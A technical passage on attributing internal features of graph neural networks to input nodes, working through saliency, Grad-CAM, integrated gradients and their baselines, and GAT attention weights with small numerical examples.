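Node a is tied for the highest sensitivity but contributes nothing to the activation, while node c has the lowest sensitivity and contributes 44 per cent of it. The contributions sum exactly to the activation because the network is linear and has no constant terms.

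*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) found the same pattern in a trained network. Each node in its graphs was a person, either sick or healthy, and either immune or not. Sick people infected their contacts unless the contact was immune or the connection was only virtual. The network predicted everyone's state after one step, and Baldassarre and Azizpour asked why it predicted that node 2, a healthy person, would fall ill. The gradient was large at node 2 itself, because a person who starts out sicker ends up sicker. This correctly describes the prediction's sensitivity, but most people would name node 1, the sick contact, as the cause. The target was an output at one node, so the case is closer to $f_k(v)$ than most published tests are.

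### From a vector to one score

Real nodes have many input entries, so $g_u$ is a vector. Saliency reduces it to a single magnitude, either the norm $\|g_u\|$ or the sum of absolute values $\sum_i |g_{u,i}|$. Gradient × input takes the signed sum $\sum_i g_{u,i}\, x_{u,i}$. Suppose two nodes both have the input (1, 1), and their gradients are (3, −3) and (1, 1). Their absolute sums are 6 and 2, so saliency ranks the first node higher, but gradient × input gives 0 and 2, which reverses the order.

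| Score | Gradient (3, −3) | Gradient (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 2 |
| Norm after dropping negative entries | 3 | 1.4 |
| Gradient × input, signed sum | 0 | 2 |

The norm and the absolute sum discard the signs of the gradient's entries, so they don't distinguish a node that suppresses the feature from one that drives it. They also ignore the input. If a carbon atom has the input (1, 0), for "carbon" and "not nitrogen", and the gradient is (0.1, 4), its saliency is about 4, nearly all of it from the nitrogen entry, even though the atom isn't nitrogen. Gradient × input gives 0.1, which leaves out how strongly the feature would respond if the atom were nitrogen. In weather models, saliency also adds slopes per degree to slopes per pascal, so its ranking of nodes depends on how the modellers scaled each variable, a problem that gradient × input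 avoids.

Opposing effects within a node cancel in the signed sum. In the table, the first node's entries raise the feature by 3 and lower it by 3, so the node scores zero. Taking absolute values of the products before adding them avoids this, but the scores no longer add up to the activation.

In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues drop negative gradient entries to keep only the parts of the input that contribute positively to a class. But a negative input with a negative gradient raises the target, so this rule is unsafe for inputs that can be below zero, such as temperature anomalies.

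Their paper and one by Baldassarre and Azizpour brought these methods from image classification to graphs around 2019. Baldassarre and Azizpour also tried guided backpropagation, which clips negative gradients throughout the backward pass, not just at the end. In the infection example, it correctly identified node 1 but gave very little weight to the connection between the two people. The clipped result is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes. Guided backpropagation is also a poor choice for a feature that depends on an absence, such as "carbon with no nitrogen neighbour", because the clipping removes inhibitory effects.

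### Grad-CAM on graphs

Grad-CAM scores the nodes of a hidden layer instead of the inputs. Let $T$ be the target, $N$ the number of nodes and $h_{n,j}^{l}$ the $j$-th entry, or channel, of node $n$'s embedding in layer $l$. In the version of Pope and colleagues, each channel gets a weight equal to its average gradient, and each node's score is the weighted sum of its own activations:

$$\alpha_j^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \frac{\partial T}{\partial h_{n,j}^{l}}, \qquad s^{l}(n) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_j \alpha_j^{l}\, h_{n,j}^{l}\right)$$

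The outer ReLU removes nodes whose total is negative. The method comes from image networks, where early layers represent edges and later layers represent things like faces, so a map of a late layer is easier to understand. In a graph network, a node's embedding in layer 3 mixes inputs from up to three hops away, so a high score on an atom may be due to its neighbours.

Pope and colleagues used a class score as $T$. For an internal feature, $T$ is $f_k(v)$ or the pooled activation, and $l$ must be a layer before the feature's own. At the feature's own layer, the gradient of $f_k(v)$ is $w_k$ at node $v$ and zero elsewhere. The channel weights are then $w_k/N$, and the score of node $n$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot h_n)/N$. This score is just the positive part of the activation map divided by $N$, so it doesn't explain the activation.

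Averaging the gradients causes a different error at an earlier layer. In the a–b–c example, the gradients of the target with respect to the first layer's values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the channel weight is 1/3. Multiplying this weight by the first-layer values of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 gives scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Node c scores highest, even though the feature at a doesn't use c's first-layer value. Multiplying each node's own gradient by its own activation gives 0.75, 1.5 and 0, which is correct for that layer. This unaveraged product is therefore better for a feature at one node. Averaging does less harm when the target is a pooled activation, because every node then feeds into it.

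Some researchers also average the maps of several layers. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2020) does this to get smoother scores for networks that classify breast tissue from graphs of cell nuclei. It also adapts Grad-CAM++, a variant in which each node's position can affect the channel weights. The paper's network has three layers, so the averaged score for a nucleus combines maps in which that nucleus represents its one-, two- and three-hop neighbourhoods.

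The early comparison of these methods on molecules doesn't settle which is more faithful. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2018) hid every atom scoring above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell most with gradients, but gradients also highlighted many atoms, so the test hid more of the molecule. Grad-CAM's maps differed most between the two classes, which helps explain a classification but has no direct equivalent for a single feature.

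### Distant nodes

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, defined a node's influence on another as the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the Jacobian between them. Dividing by the total over all nodes gives an influence distribution. They proved that, for networks that average over neighbours, this distribution equals, in expectation, the distribution of a random walk with as many steps as the network has layers. The proof assumes that all routes through the ReLUs are equally likely to be active. In the linear a–b–c example, the influence distribution for a exactly matches a two-step walk from a, which ends at a, b or c with probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6.

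Heat maps of trained networks also looked much like the random walks. A saliency map may therefore show little more than the shape of the graph around $v$. In a densely connected part of a social network, the walk spreads almost evenly over all nodes within a few steps, while in a tree-like part it stays local. A sensible check is to compute the random-walk distribution from $v$ and see where the feature's saliency differs from it.

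The walk also explains why gradients shrink with distance. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, proved an upper bound for a network with $m$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_v^{m}}{\partial x_u}\right\|_1 \le (c\,w\,p)^m\,(S^m)_{vu}$$

In the first factor, $c$ is the steepest slope of the nonlinearity, $w$ is the largest weight and $p$ is the number of entries in an embedding. This factor is the same for every pair of nodes. The matrix $S$ holds the weights each node uses to combine its own embedding with its neighbours', so $(S^m)_{vu}$ adds up the weighted walks of $m$ steps between $v$ and $u$. If few walks connect two nodes and the weights are small relative to the number of neighbours, the bound falls exponentially with distance. The embedding at $v$ then barely responds to $u$, a problem known as over-squashing.

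Wider layers raise the bound for all pairs of nodes alike, while adding many more layers generally leads to vanishing gradients. Shortcuts change the second factor. A virtual node connected to all the others shortens every path, but *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) notes that this shared hub gives all nodes the same importance. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that over-squashing can also affect nodes that are fairly close together, so distance isn't the only cause.

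A tiny gradient at a distant node can be correct. Along a path where each node averages itself and two neighbours, the gradient from eight hops away after eight layers is $(1/3)^8$, or 1/6,561, so a single node at that distance contributes very little unless its input is huge. The map misleads when many such nodes matter together. The gradients in the averaging network sum to 1, so many nodes with small gradients can together outweigh a few with large ones. For a cyclone feature, moisture over a wide stretch of ocean could matter as a whole even if no single mesh node there has a large gradient.

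Adding up the scores by distance shows such an effect. Bamberger and colleagues summarise it as the average distance to the input nodes, weighted by the size of their gradients. For the feature at a, this is $\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{5}{12}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 2 = 0.75$ hops. Weighting by gradient × input instead gives 1.44 hops, so the activation came from farther away than the gradients alone would indicate.

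### Max pooling

If a network pools a feature by taking its maximum over the nodes, the gradient of the pooled value is the gradient at the node with the largest activation. In a molecule with two nitro groups, a nitro feature may be strong at both, but only the atoms that contribute to the larger activation get a score. Deleting that group might barely change the pooled value, because the other group's activation would then be the maximum.

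The same problem occurs during message passing when nodes take the maximum over their neighbours. Baldassarre and Azizpour note that several sick contacts could each explain an infection, but the gradient goes to only one of them. Replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation in the backward pass spreads the credit, but with many neighbours much of it can go to irrelevant ones. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest searching for the inputs that would give a similar prediction if the network had chosen them as the maximum. For an internal feature, a simpler way to avoid the problem at the pooling step is to explain $f_k(v)$ separately at each node where the feature is strong.

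### Units that are off or saturated

A unit with zero slope passes no gradient back. In the a–b–c example, let $h_a = 2.25$ be the averaged value at a, and compute the feature from it in four ways:

| Feature | Activation | Gradients at a, b, c | Sum of gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_a$ | 2.25 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 2.25 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_a - 2)$ | 0.25 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 2.25 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_a - 2.5)$ | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
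| $\min(h_a, 2)$ | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 2, the contributions add up to nine times the activation, because none of them includes the constant −2. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) list this as a weakness of gradient × input in networks with constant terms, and add that gradients become noisy in deep networks.

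With a threshold of 2.5, the unit is off and every score is zero, even though raising c's input from 6 to 8 would switch it on. A ReLU that is off in an earlier layer also blocks gradients from passing through it. A neighbour that suppressed the unit therefore gets no credit for doing so.

The capped feature is the most misleading case because its gradient is zero even though the feature is at its maximum. Setting c's input to zero would lower the feature from 2 to 1.25, so c clearly matters. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński et al., 2026) reports that both saliency and gradient × input collapse in graph networks whose final step saturates like this. Integrated gradients avoid the problem by also including gradients at weaker inputs, where the feature's gradient is not zero.

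A gradient therefore predicts only the effect of small changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using such scores to suggest hypotheses about a circuit, not to certify one.

### Inactive TopK latents

When a latent of a TopK sparse autoencoder is among the top $K$, its gradient is the same as that of its encoder score, $e_k \cdot (h_v - b)$. Otherwise its gradient is zero, even if its score is just below the cutoff.

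Suppose $K = 2$ and four latents score 3.1, 2.3, 2.4 and −1.0, so the latents scoring 3.1 and 2.4 are active. If a change at some node raises the 2.3 to 2.5, that latent's activation jumps from 0 to 2.5 and the activation of the latent scoring 2.4 drops to 0. The gradients predict neither change, because they are computed with the set of active latents held fixed. This may matter most at the edges of a storm on a map of GraphCast's cyclone latent.

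Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often such switches occur in small language models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, and reducing it by a tenth did so in 19 to 25 per cent. For one pair of autoencoders, predictions that kept the original selection of latents had a median error of 0.739 relative to the true change. Applying the gradients to all the encoder scores and then choosing the top $K$ again cut the error to 0.121. The rates may differ in graph networks, but the top-$K$ cut-off works the same way.

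For node attribution, the remedy is to differentiate the encoder score instead of the activation. The scores for an active latent stay the same, and an inactive one is no longer zero everywhere. To explain why latent $k$ was active rather than its closest inactive rival $j$, one can differentiate the gap between their scores:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_u}\left[e_k \cdot (h_v - b) - e_j \cdot (h_v - b)\right] = (e_k - e_j)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial h_v}{\partial x_u}$$

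This leaves out any constant terms the encoder adds to individual scores, since they don't affect the gradient. Li calls the gap the latent's margin when the rival's score is positive. A small margin means the latent could easily have been inactive.

Predicting the latents better did not improve predictions of the model's output. When Li wrote the predicted activations back into a model and tested its grammar, the mean error was 0.285 with the new selection and 0.146 with the original one. The test left out the change in the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which normally offsets much of the jump. Choosing the top $K$ again is therefore useful for explaining a latent, but not necessarily for linking it to a prediction.

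## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

A gradient describes a feature's behaviour at a single point, where the feature may already have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to address this. The method starts from a baseline input that represents the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the gradients along the way.

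### Adding up gradients along a path

Let $X$ contain the inputs of all nodes and $X'$ their baseline values, and write $F(X)$ for the target, here $f_k(v)$. The score for entry $i$ of node $u$'s input is

$$\phi_{u,i} = (x_{u,i} - x'_{u,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(X' + \alpha (X - X')\right)}{\partial x_{u,i}}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. A node's score is the signed sum over its entries.

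The scores of all nodes add up to the feature's activation minus its activation at the baseline, a property called completeness. It follows from the chain rule. The sum of all the gradients, each multiplied by the total change in its input, is the rate at which $F$ changes along the path, so

$$\sum_{u,i} \phi_{u,i} = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F\left(X' + \alpha (X - X')\right) d\alpha = F(X) - F(X')$$

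The capped feature $\min(h_a, 2)$ from the a–b–c chain had a gradient of zero at all three nodes. With a baseline of zeros, $h_a$ rises from 0 to 2.25 along the path and reaches the cap 8/9 of the way. Up to that point the gradients are 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. The scores are therefore 8/9 of the uncapped contributions: 0 for a, 1.11 for b and 0.89 for c, which add up to 2. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_a - 2.5)$, integrated gradients still gives every node a score of zero, because that unit is off along the whole path.

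Software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5 per cent, though they used up to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. For the capped feature, ten points give a total of 1.8 instead of 2, and fifty give 1.98. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with $F(X) - F(X')$ and adding points if the two disagree. Even if they match, the attributions to individual nodes may be wrong, because errors at different nodes can cancel. With 50 points, explaining a GraphCast feature at every mesh node would take about two million backward passes per weather snapshot.

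Completeness requires $F$ to be continuous, and the activation of a TopK latent isn't. Suppose a latent's encoder score rises steadily from 0 to 3 along the path, and the latent enters the top $K$ when the score reaches 2. Its activation jumps from 0 to 2 and then climbs to 3. The gradients leave out the jump, so the attributions add up to 1 however many points one uses. As with plain gradients, using the encoder score as the target solves this and gives the full 3.

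### Two marked neighbours

Suppose a feature detects that at least one of two neighbours is marked, for instance as nitrogen:

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

When both neighbours are marked, the input is (1, 1), the ReLU is off, $f$ is 1, and both gradients are zero. On the path from (0, 0), $f$ reaches 1 at the halfway point. Each gradient is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so each neighbour scores 0.5. Deleting either neighbour alone doesn't change $f$, because $f(0, 1)$ and $f(1, 0)$ are also 1.

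Both answers are correct. Integrated gradients divide up the difference in output between no marks and two marks, and the neighbours play identical roles, so each gets half. Deleting one neighbour compares two marks with one, and the second mark is redundant. Integrated gradients give the same answer as deletion if the baseline is the input with that neighbour's mark removed. On the path from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the ReLU is off throughout, so neighbour 1 scores zero.

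A score of 0.5 also doesn't show whether either neighbour would have been enough. A feature that needs both, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, gets the same scores:

| At (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | Either neighbour is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each neighbour | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each neighbour | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop after deleting one neighbour | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after deleting both | 1 | 1 |

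Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much broader limitation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers any method that is complete and also linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question concretely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Here, deleting each neighbour in turn and then both is enough to tell the two rules apart.

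The equal split depends on the path too. Marking neighbour 1 first and neighbour 2 second gives scores of 1 and 0, which also satisfy completeness. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, gives each neighbour 0.5 again, but this average doesn't always match integrated gradients. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while averaging over orders gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

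They argued that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness together with three other basic requirements. They based this on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, where the counterpart of integrated gradients is called the Aumann–Shapley method. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim is false as stated, because the theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises, but raising an input can lower a network's output. The claim becomes true with the added requirement that no score may be negative if the target never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input.

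Rules that either of two features can satisfy also make explanations harder to evaluate. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, trained graph networks to predict labels they had assigned using rules about molecular fragments. If a rule allowed either of two fragments, they compared the atom scores with each fragment alone and with both together, and kept the best match.

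### Zero, average or removed

All-zero node inputs are the most common baseline, but their meaning depends on the encoding. If an atom's input has one entry per element, zeros describe an atom of no element. If a weather model's inputs are standardised, zeros describe average weather.

Any input entry that equals its baseline scores zero, whatever its effect. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a blackbird with a black baseline, where the bird's black pixels score zero. In the chains where nitrogen is 1 and everything else is 0, carbon atoms score zero for the same reason, even for a feature that detects "carbon with no nitrogen neighbour". Giving carbon its own input entry removes the problem.

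The activation at the baseline also matters. If a feature is at 0.7 there and at 1.0 on the actual graph, the scores explain only the remaining 0.3. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the target is near zero, but add that this isn't enough, since a carefully perturbed image of something else can also score zero. McCloskey and colleagues wanted the all-zero molecule to get a neutral prediction of 0.5 and had to train the network to give it, which isn't an option for a feature in a finished model. Each training batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 all-zero molecules labelled as positive, and 33 labelled as negative.

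An average input is a natural choice for weather, but it can reverse the picture. In the a–b–c chain the inputs are 0, 3 and 6, with an average of 3:

| Baseline | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at every node | 0 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 2.25 |
| 3 at every node | −1.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

Node a now has the largest score in magnitude, and it is negative because a's input is below average. Node b's score drops to zero because its input is exactly average. The scores have a negative sum because the activation at the baseline is 3, which is higher than the activation at the actual input. Higgs and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method requires naming a baseline, since this makes the question explicit, but they warn that an average state may never occur. For example, an average of many weather maps has no sharp storms or fronts.

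One way around this is to compute the scores against many real baselines and average them. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the averaged scores then sum to the activation minus its average over the baselines. For a cyclone feature, the baselines could be storm-free days from the same season, so the scores would explain why the feature is stronger than usual for the time of year. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of baselines.

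Removing a node can have a different effect from setting its input to zero. With c's input at zero, the feature at a falls from 2.25 to 1.25. With c removed, it falls only to 1.5, because b no longer includes a zero in its average. Removing b also cuts off c, and the feature falls to 0. The two operations are equivalent in some networks. Matuszek and colleagues built networks in which each message is a product that includes both nodes' inputs, so a zeroed node can neither send nor receive messages as long as no constant term is positive. McCloskey and colleagues point out that removing an atom can leave a molecule that breaks the rules of valency, and that the prediction may change for that reason alone.

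### What lies between the baseline and the input

The usual path changes the node inputs and leaves the edges fixed. Halfway from a zero baseline, a molecule has all its bonds, but each carbon atom's input features are at half their real values. No such molecule occurs in the training data, yet its gradients count towards the scores. Matuszek and colleagues built two networks that make identical predictions on real molecules but have different integrated-gradient maps. They also found that gradients that appear only partway along the path caused another error, giving credit to an atom that never changes the output.

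Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a straight-line path from a zero baseline ignores the graph's structure. Their method follows the shortest paths through the graph from a distant node to the node they want to explain. At each hop, it multiplies the change in node inputs by the gradient, so it uses only input vectors that belong to nodes in the graph. It does not satisfy ordinary completeness because it sums the scores from several paths.

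They tested the new method on three-layer networks that classify nodes, setting the inputs of the highest-scoring nodes to zero and measuring the drop in the prediction. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline did badly, since zeroing its chosen nodes made the prediction stronger on all four synthetic datasets. Zeroing the new method's nodes lowered the prediction by about 0.01 to 0.06. Those nodes' overlap with the true explanation was still low, at 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap for the zero baseline was less than 0.02. The results are a reason to be wary of zero baselines for class scores, but there is no equivalent test for internal features.

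Fixed edges get no scores, but if a network takes bond descriptions as inputs, the path can include them. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Its inputs described each atom and each pair of atoms, including pairs that were not bonded, and the baseline set all of them to zero. For one molecule, bonded pairs accounted for 46 per cent of the prediction and other pairs for −3 per cent, which leaves 57 per cent for the atoms. To get a map of atoms alone, McCloskey and colleagues split each pair's score equally between its two atoms, which makes it impossible to tell whether an atom's score came from its element or its bonds.

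In a related version of the network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. The scores were faithful to the network and revealed a flaw in its architecture, which didn't fully mix the atom and pair information. As a result, atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically to the prediction, whichever atoms they were bonded to.

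### APEX and exact integration

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, eliminate the approximation error by changing the network. Their framework, APEX, uses PolyGIN, a version of GIN that replaces ReLU with the function $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned, and replaces normalisation with a learned scaling. This makes every embedding a polynomial in the node inputs.

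Each block of the network at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so after $L$ blocks the degree is at most $2^L$, and the gradient along the path has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with $m$ points integrates any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly, so $2^{L-1}$ points are enough. For example, the one-block network $f = x + \theta x^2$ needs a single point. With a baseline of 0, its gradient along the path is $1 + 2\theta\alpha x$, which equals $1 + \theta x$ at the midpoint $\alpha = 1/2$. Multiplying by $x$ gives exactly $f$.

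Feng and colleagues tested four-block networks, which need eight points, and with eight the error in the total fell to the level of rounding error. This advantage soon disappears in deeper networks, since ten blocks would need up to 512 points. Repeated squaring can also make the numbers inside a deep network very large.

The restriction excludes ReLU, batch normalisation and the softmax used in attention, so APEX can't explain most existing models. The target must be a raw class score, not a probability. The loss of accuracy was small, but three of the five PolyGIN models needed much longer training:

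| Dataset | GIN accuracy | PolyGIN accuracy | Training epochs, GIN / PolyGIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (synthetic) | 97.29% | 96.43% | 4,000 / 9,000 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 89.90% | 89.85% | 500 / 1,000 |
| BACE (molecules) | 83.62% | 84.34% | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Graph-SST2 (text) | 90.95% | 90.23% | 20 / 20 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 81.78% | 80.98% | 100 / 800 |

To test fidelity, Feng and colleagues scrambled the inputs of the highest-scoring nodes and measured how far the predicted probability fell. They also did the reverse, scrambling the inputs of all the other nodes. APEX did better on both measures than five other methods, including Grad-CAM and ordinary integrated gradients with 50 points. But when they applied every method to the same PolyGIN models, ordinary integrated gradients did almost as well as APEX. Exact integration therefore hardly changes which nodes rank highest,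 though it saves computation. The other methods improved little or did worse when applied to PolyGIN, so the architecture doesn't help explanations in general.

These tests concern class scores, but the degree bound applies at every layer, so a neuron or linear direction after the second block needs only two points. Exactness does not settle the choice of baseline, and an exact total can still be divided among the wrong nodes. The same caution applies to *MolLedger* (2026), which describes a network whose atom scores add up exactly to its prediction by construction.

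### GRAFT and averaging over many nodes

A single map explains one activation on one graph, whereas *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) combines integrated gradients from many nodes to find out what a network relies on for a whole class. Its "features" are input attributes, such as whether a word occurs in a scientific paper, not the internal features discussed in earlier sections. For each class, GRAFT picks ten nodes whose final embeddings are as different from one another as possible. It computes integrated gradients of the class score for each node, with a zero baseline and 50 points, then averages each attribute's absolute scores to rank the attributes rather than the nodes.

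Sahoo and Mishra tested whether GRAFT could detect a shortcut. They added an artificial attribute to 95 per cent of the nodes in one class and 5 per cent of the others, then retrained the network. GRAFT ranked the artificial attribute among the top three for that class in all eleven combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine. The test is less demanding than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, counting how often each attribute occurs in the class would also have found it.

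A comparison with gradient × input is more informative. Sahoo and Mishra kept only the top 20 attributes for each class and measured how much accuracy the network retained. Integrated gradients did better in all eight tests on two citation datasets, in one case retaining 0.718 against 0.405. On a small dataset of web pages, the two methods tied in three of four tests. Each test used a single trained network. Sahoo and Mishra also caution that a zero baseline suits dense attributes less well than sparse ones, where zero means that a word is absent.

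Sahoo and Mishra state that a class's averaged scores still add up to the average gap between the class score and its baseline value. Because GRAFT takes the scores' absolute values, this holds only if none of them were negative beforehand.

The same approach could work for an internal feature, with $f_k(v)$ as the target and the averages taken over nodes where the feature is strong. Ranking nodes instead of attributes would require a way to match nodes across graphs. For GraphCast's cyclone latent, one could average the scores by distance and direction from the storm's centre, which would show whether the latent usually depends on the eye or on moist air farther away.

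GRAFT goes directly from inputs to class scores, so it doesn't show which internal features carry the effect. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a formula that does. For a model output $Y$, the part of an input's score that passes through feature $k$ at node $v$ is

$$(x_{u,i} - x'_{u,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial f_k(v)}\, \frac{\partial f_k(v)}{\partial x_{u,i}}\, d\alpha$$

If $k$ is a neuron in a layer that all information must pass through, summing these parts over every neuron and node in that layer gives the ordinary integrated gradients of $Y$.

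## Attention weights within and across layers

For each node, a graph neural network with attention assigns the neighbours weights that sum to one. These weights resemble an attribution, and the network computes them in its forward pass, so reading them takes no gradients, baselines or extra runs. But a weight is only the proportion in which a neighbour's message enters the node's update, and the message's effect on a particular feature also depends on its content.

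### GAT and GATv2

A layer of GAT scores each neighbour, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the weighted messages:

$$e_{vu} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(a^{\top}[W h_v \,\|\, W h_u]\right), \qquad \alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{j}\exp(e_{vj})}, \qquad h_v' = \sigma\left(\sum_{u}\alpha_{vu}\, W h_u\right)$$

The bars denote joining two vectors end to end. The network learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $a$ during training. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The middle step is a softmax, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The neighbours usually include $v$ itself. Many networks run several such mechanisms, called heads, in parallel and join their outputs.

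Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, showed that this attention is more limited than it looks. If one splits $a$ into a half for each node, the score becomes

$$e_{vu} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(a_1^{\top} W h_v + a_2^{\top} W h_u\right)$$

The term with $h_v$ is the same for every neighbour, and neither LeakyReLU nor the softmax changes the order of the scores. The ranking of the neighbours therefore does not depend on $h_v$. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

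Suppose three neighbours have values of 2, 1 and 0 for the second term. At a node whose own term is 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a node whose own term is −3, all three sums are negative. A LeakyReLU with a slope of 0.2 shrinks the gaps between them, so the weights are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The receiving node's term has changed how much the weights differ, but not their order.

GATv2 applies the nonlinearity before the vector $a$:

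$$e_{vu} = a^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(W[h_v \,\|\, h_u]\right)$$

In GATv2, the score no longer splits into a part for each node, so every node can rank its neighbours differently. Brody and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a lookup task. Each "key" node had a letter and a number, each "query" node had only a letter, and every query was connected to every key. The network had to give each query the number of the key with the same letter. GAT with one head couldn't fit the training data. With eight heads it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 solved the task perfectly with one head, even with 100 keys.

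In a GAT head, a node that gets a higher attention weight than another in one neighbourhood also gets a higher weight in every other neighbourhood they share. A map of the weights therefore partly shows which nodes score highly regardless of the target.

### Attention times message

To find what a neighbour contributes to feature $k$, one projects its message onto the feature's direction $w_k$. Before the nonlinearity $\sigma$, the feature at $v$ is

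$$w_k \cdot \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\, W h_u = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\, s_u, \qquad s_u = w_k \cdot W h_u$$

In this layer, node $u$ contributes $\alpha_{vu} s_u$ to feature $k$ of node $v$, where $\alpha_{vu}$ is the attention weight and $s_u$ is the projected message for feature $k$. A head uses the same weights for every feature it feeds, so the weights can't show which node contributed most to a particular feature.

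Take a node with three neighbours, p, q and r, and two features that read from the same head:

| | p | q | r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Projected message, feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | |
| Contribution to feature 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Projected message, feature 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | |
| Contribution to feature 2 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

Node p gets the most attention but supplies none of feature 1's activation, while r supplies 1.2 of the 1.3. For feature 2, p supplies more than the whole activation and r lowers it. An attention map would rank p first for both features. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) similarly warns that a patch in an image transformer can receive high attention without being important for the class score.

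*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed a similar correction for language models, using the length of the weighted message, $\|\alpha_{vu} W h_u\|$, instead of the weight alone. The length reflects how much a node sends, but it has no sign and, like the weight, it is the same for every feature. For example, node p could send a long message with no component along feature 1. The projection is therefore better for attributing a single feature.

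When a layer concatenates the outputs of several attention heads, each neuron in the result comes from one head, and only that head's weights affect it in that layer. The activation along a direction that spans several heads is the sum of their contributions. In either case, the decomposition divides the activation among the embeddings that entered the layer. In the first layer these are the node inputs, but in later layers they already mix information from several nodes.

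### When a node with an empty message matters

Node p supplies nothing to feature 1, but it still affects it, because the weights compete. To measure this effect, one can differentiate the feature with respect to an attention score $e_{vu}$. Raising one score raises that node's weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{vj}}{\partial e_{vu}} = \alpha_{vj}\left(\delta_{ju} - \alpha_{vu}\right)$$

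where $\delta_{ju}$ is 1 if $j$ and $u$ are the same node and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the messages and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial e_{vu}}\sum_j \alpha_{vj} s_j = \alpha_{vu}\left(s_u - \sum_j \alpha_{vj} s_j\right)$$

Giving a node more attention raises the feature only if that node's message is above the weighted average. For feature 1 the average is 1.3, so the derivative is 0.6 × (0 − 1.3) = −0.78 for p, −0.03 for q and 0.81 for r. Node p already has the most attention, and giving it more would lower the feature most.

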